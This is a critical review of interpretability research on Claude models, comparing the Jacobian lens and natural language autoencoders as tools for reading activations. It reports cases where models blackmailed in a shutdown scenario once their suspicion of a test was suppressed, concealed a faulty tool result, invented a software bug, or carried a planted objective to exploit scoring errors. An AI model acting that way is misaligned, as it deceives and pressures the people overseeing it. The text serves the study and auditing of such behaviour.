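One of the paper's experiments shows that a word can appear in the lens without the model using it for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and replaced, for example, its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked to name the language, the model then said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so someone who read only the lens couldn't have told which tasks relied on that name.

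The model can also use a property that the lens doesn't show. It correctly continued a passage in the past tense while "past" was absent from the readout, and the word appeared only in response to a question about the tense. A concept's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

A word's appearance in the lens also doesn't necessarily mean that the model is concentrating on it. In one experiment, the prompt told Claude to think about a topic, such as citrus fruits, while copying out a sentence about a painting. Fruit words appeared in the lens, which almost never happened when the prompt didn't mention fruit. But mentioning the topic without telling Claude to think about it produced nearly as many, and telling Claude not to think about it did little to reduce them.

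Chance is also a problem in case studies. A researcher who looks at the top ten words at 25 layers and 400 positions has 100,000 entries to search, and some will probably look meaningful. When Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to invent one, "panic" appeared at a comma. To judge whether that is meaningful, a reader needs to know how often "panic" appears in ordinary coding sessions, which the paper doesn't report.

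The researchers did make such a comparison when they scored the model's suspicion that it was being tested. They based the score on two words, "fictional" and "simulation", and measured it against a hundred unrelated words. Ten of 16 sets of safety and capability tests scored higher than ordinary conversations with Claude. The other six didn't, so a low score can't show that the model mistook a test for real use.

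Gurnee and colleagues report other limits of the tool. It has vectors only for single tokens, so "blackmail" may appear as "black". The readout is a list without grammar, so it can't show how "spider" and "legs" are related. They can't interpret some readouts or predict which new tasks will need the J-space, and they warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it.

### Auditing with the lens

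In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The lens showed "leverage", "threat", "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the J-lens vectors for words like "fake" and "fictional". Across 180 runs, the share in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13.

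The first result is partly built in, because removing vectors that make the model say "fake" should make it say "fake" less often. The second is more interesting because, if the removal had no effect and the runs were independent, all 13 attempts would fall on that side less than once in 8,000 experiments. But the researchers compared the altered model only with the untouched one. Removing an equal number of unrelated word vectors would show whether general damage to the model could have had the same effect. The obvious baseline is to read Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning, and the 71% means that this would have revealed in most runs that the model suspected a test.

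A training experiment had a better control. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 mid-task and trained it to write reflections on principles such as honesty. They then tested it, without interruptions, on reporting work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the vectors for 176 ethics-related words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. On a second test, the removal also made the original model more deceptive, so not all of the effect was specific to the training.

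They also applied the lens to the model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had trained to exploit errors in automated scoring. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a version without the hidden objective, and neither appeared with the logit lens. The researchers knew what the objective was, so this was not a blind audit. An investigator who didn't know would have had to pick the two words out of a list that also included "AI", "chat" and "assistant".

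### Describing an activation in sentences

An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call them the verbaliser and the reconstructor. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description. The reconstructor sees only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the error:

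error = average of |h − rebuilt h|²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. The score is the share of variance explained:

score = 1 − error / error from always guessing the average activation

If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the NLA has an error of 3, the score is 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

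Without initial training, the verbaliser writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained it to produce summaries of the text up to the point where they took the activation, using examples written by Claude Opus 4.5. This training alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. It also teaches an NLA to describe what a passage is about before it is rewarded for describing an activation.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a description true

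The training rewards any text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, so in principle "banana" could come to stand for Russian in a code shared by the two models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so a code that depends on exact wording is unlikely.

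False statements in plain English are harder to rule out. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA's output wrongly stated that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. If activations for passages on Korean history resemble one another, the reconstructor still produces roughly the right activation from the wrong title, so a false detail can earn nearly the same reward as a true one.

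Gurnee and colleagues, several of whom also worked on NLAs, warn that because the verbaliser and reconstructor train together, the verbaliser may learn to include made-up details that the reconstructor learns to use. They tried training the reconstructor first and then freezing it. They expect this method to produce fewer made-up details, but it explained much less of the variance.

The verbaliser is also a version of Claude and can make its own inferences. Suppose an activation records that an email mentions an affair and a planned shutdown. The verbaliser could infer that such a neat scenario is a test and write that the model suspects one. This would read like a report of the original model's belief even if the verbaliser had made the inference itself.

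Variance explained is also a poor measure of what influences the model's answers. In the two-step questions, the J-space component of a concept accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance but had the most influence on the answer. An NLA could explain 70% of the variance and still miss that component.

Even a true description with a perfect score would only identify the activation. To explain the model's answer, researchers would still have to find out how earlier layers produced the activation and what later layers do with it.

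### Invented details

*Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, acknowledges that nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, because nobody knows what an activation encodes. A description's claims about the input text are easier to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 extract these claims and compare them with the text. Many were false; for example, the descriptions of a poem about a rabbit referred to earlier lines that didn't exist.

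The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, while reconstruction kept improving. This is the clearest evidence that the reconstruction score doesn't measure whether the claims are true. Claims about the general subject were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several token positions were right more often than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too unreliable for checking individual claims.

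The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes. This is sensible, though neighbouring activations may be similar enough to produce the same mistake repeatedly. The researchers were also able to test the advice only on claims about the text, so it may not hold for claims about what the model believes, which are the ones auditors care about.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, avoids calling even obvious errors false. If an NLA's description says that a baking recipe is about dogs, the post calls it "implausible", because the underlying computation might conceivably involve dogs. This caution is reasonable, but it makes NLAs harder to test.

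### Hypotheses that led somewhere

NLAs have been most convincing as a source of ideas that other methods could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. and got a reply in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian at points in the prompt before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was changed to "champagne". Across five such transcripts, the descriptions repeatedly named the language the model would later use and almost never named other foreign languages. The team suspected that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

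In another case, a faulty tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum. Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand. This indicated where to look, and an attribution graph provided supporting evidence about the mechanism.

For a test by intervention, the researchers edit a description, run both versions through the reconstructor, and steer the model with the difference:

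direction = rebuilt activation from edited text − rebuilt activation from original text

Opus 4.6 normally finished a rhyme about a carrot with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". Steering worked about half the time, and some of the new endings were odd. They point out that the edit might simply have promoted the word "mouse".

Their second test avoids that problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers replaced mentions of reward in the description with mentions of penalty. Steering with the resulting vector produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector, and the model still always answered with a number.

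This is good evidence that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a useful steering direction, but weaker evidence that the original description was true. The researchers could write a description by hand, without looking at the activation, and make the same edit. If that steered the model just as well, the success would be due to the reconstructor and not to the verbaliser's description.

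### Suspicions that the model doesn't voice

In a version of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 declined to use the affair and never wrote that it suspected a test. In NLA descriptions, however, the situation felt like "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked whether such descriptions become more or less common when they should.

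The researchers compared safety and capability tests with real use, steered the model towards or away from treating a conversation as a test, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. In each case the descriptions changed in the expected direction, including in transcripts where the model said almost nothing about being tested.

For each transcript, the researchers sampled 50 token positions and counted the transcript as suspicious if even one description mentioned a test. If a grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, this rule would flag

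1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

of innocent transcripts. In fact, it flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. So false alarms of this kind don't seem to explain the results.

A realistic rewrite makes the text look less like a test to any reader, including the verbaliser, so the verbaliser's own inferences might affect its verdict. Gurnee and colleagues found that their two-word J-lens score tended to agree with NLA verdicts at the same positions, with an AUROC of 0.853. This agreement is limited support because both tools read the same activations, and both might detect that a passage looks artificial without showing what the model concludes from it.

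When a model has a planted objective, investigators' findings can be checked against a known answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave NLAs to AI agents investigating the model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used in their audit. These agents found the cause of the model's misbehaviour more effectively than the baselines did, and could succeed without the training data. This is an advance on the original audit, in which all the successful teams had the training data.

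It is less clear that the agents were reading activations. If the verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, as the method prescribes, its weights may already have encoded the hidden objective. It could then produce text about the objective regardless of which activation it received. An auditor may not care where the clue came from, but the claim that the NLA read it from an activation depends on ruling out the verbaliser's own weights as the source.

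### Which tool helps an investigator more?

Gurnee and colleagues compared the two tools, along with SAEs, on 18 claims about six Opus 4.6 transcripts. An AI investigator could request a readout at any position, and another model graded the investigator's answers out of ten. The J-lens did about as well as the NLA on four of the six transcripts. On the other two, the J-lens scored 4.5 and 6.0, while the NLA scored 10.0 and 9.9. Overall, the J-lens did somewhat better than SAEs.

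The correct answers came from the NLA paper, so the comparison favoured NLAs. In the transcript with the Russian reply, for example, the J-lens lost points because it showed no sign of Russian before "vodka". The NLA may have detected something the J-lens missed, or it may have been wrong. The comparison also had no investigator who saw only the transcript, so it can't show how much any tool added.

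Another comparison in the J-lens paper bears on whether the lens is needed for single words. The researchers built a vector for each word by averaging activations from passages in which that word was about to come next, then adjusting for how activations normally vary. These vectors did about as well as J-lens vectors at both reading and swapping single-token concepts, and much better for multi-token words. But they require hundreds of runs per word and a vocabulary chosen in advance, so the J-lens takes far less computation for looking up any token.

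### Work on open models

Outsiders can't rerun the main experiments because they don't have the weights of the Claude models. Anthropic has released code for both tools, and Neuronpedia lets people try them on open models. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, works through a small J-lens example on one such model. The example is a useful demonstration, but it can't confirm success rates measured on 50 questions and three versions of Claude.

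Slava Chalnev developed a method closely related to NLAs at about the same time, which is some independent evidence that the design can be made to work. It doesn't show whether the descriptions of Claude's suspicions are true.

### The two tools, test by test

| | Jacobian lens | Natural language autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Level of claim supported | Decodable from a readout alone; used, where a swap changes the answer as predicted | Decodable for broad themes; some evidence of use where an edit worked |
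| Chance | Target words rarely appear without a prompt about them; no test on random weights | Few false alarms in ordinary coding sessions; still needs a test with mismatched activations |
| Labels | Often name known steps, but miss some properties and most longer words | Themes fairly reliable; false details common throughout training |
| Intervention | 54 to 70% success on two-step questions, with good controls | About half of attempts in the poem; better than a random vector for rewards |
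| Mechanism | Partial, with most influence outside the named words | None from descriptions alone; other methods supplied it |
| Baselines | Better than the logit lens; about equal to averaged activations for single tokens | Beat the baselines in an audit of one model |

The most useful control missing for the J-lens is a model that keeps the trained embedding and unembedding matrices but has random layers between them. If a lens built for that model also listed words that suited the prompt, readouts alone would be much weaker evidence of anything the trained model had learned. The swap results would still count as evidence, because a model with random layers can't answer the two-step questions. To support a claim about mechanism, researchers would have to trace every step of some behaviour, including the parts the lens can't name, and predict what happens on new prompts when they break each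 step.

The verdict on natural language autoencoders depends more on experiments, which need no new theory. Researchers could give the verbaliser an activation from a different text and count how often it makes the same claims about being tested or having a hidden objective. They could also train one copy of a model to treat a set of prompts as tests and another to treat them as real requests, then use one verbaliser, trained on neither copy, to describe both. If the descriptions differed to match each copy's training, they would be tracking something beyond the text, and the case for reading beliefs from them would be much stronger. If they were the same for both copies, auditors should treat them as informed guesses based on the text.
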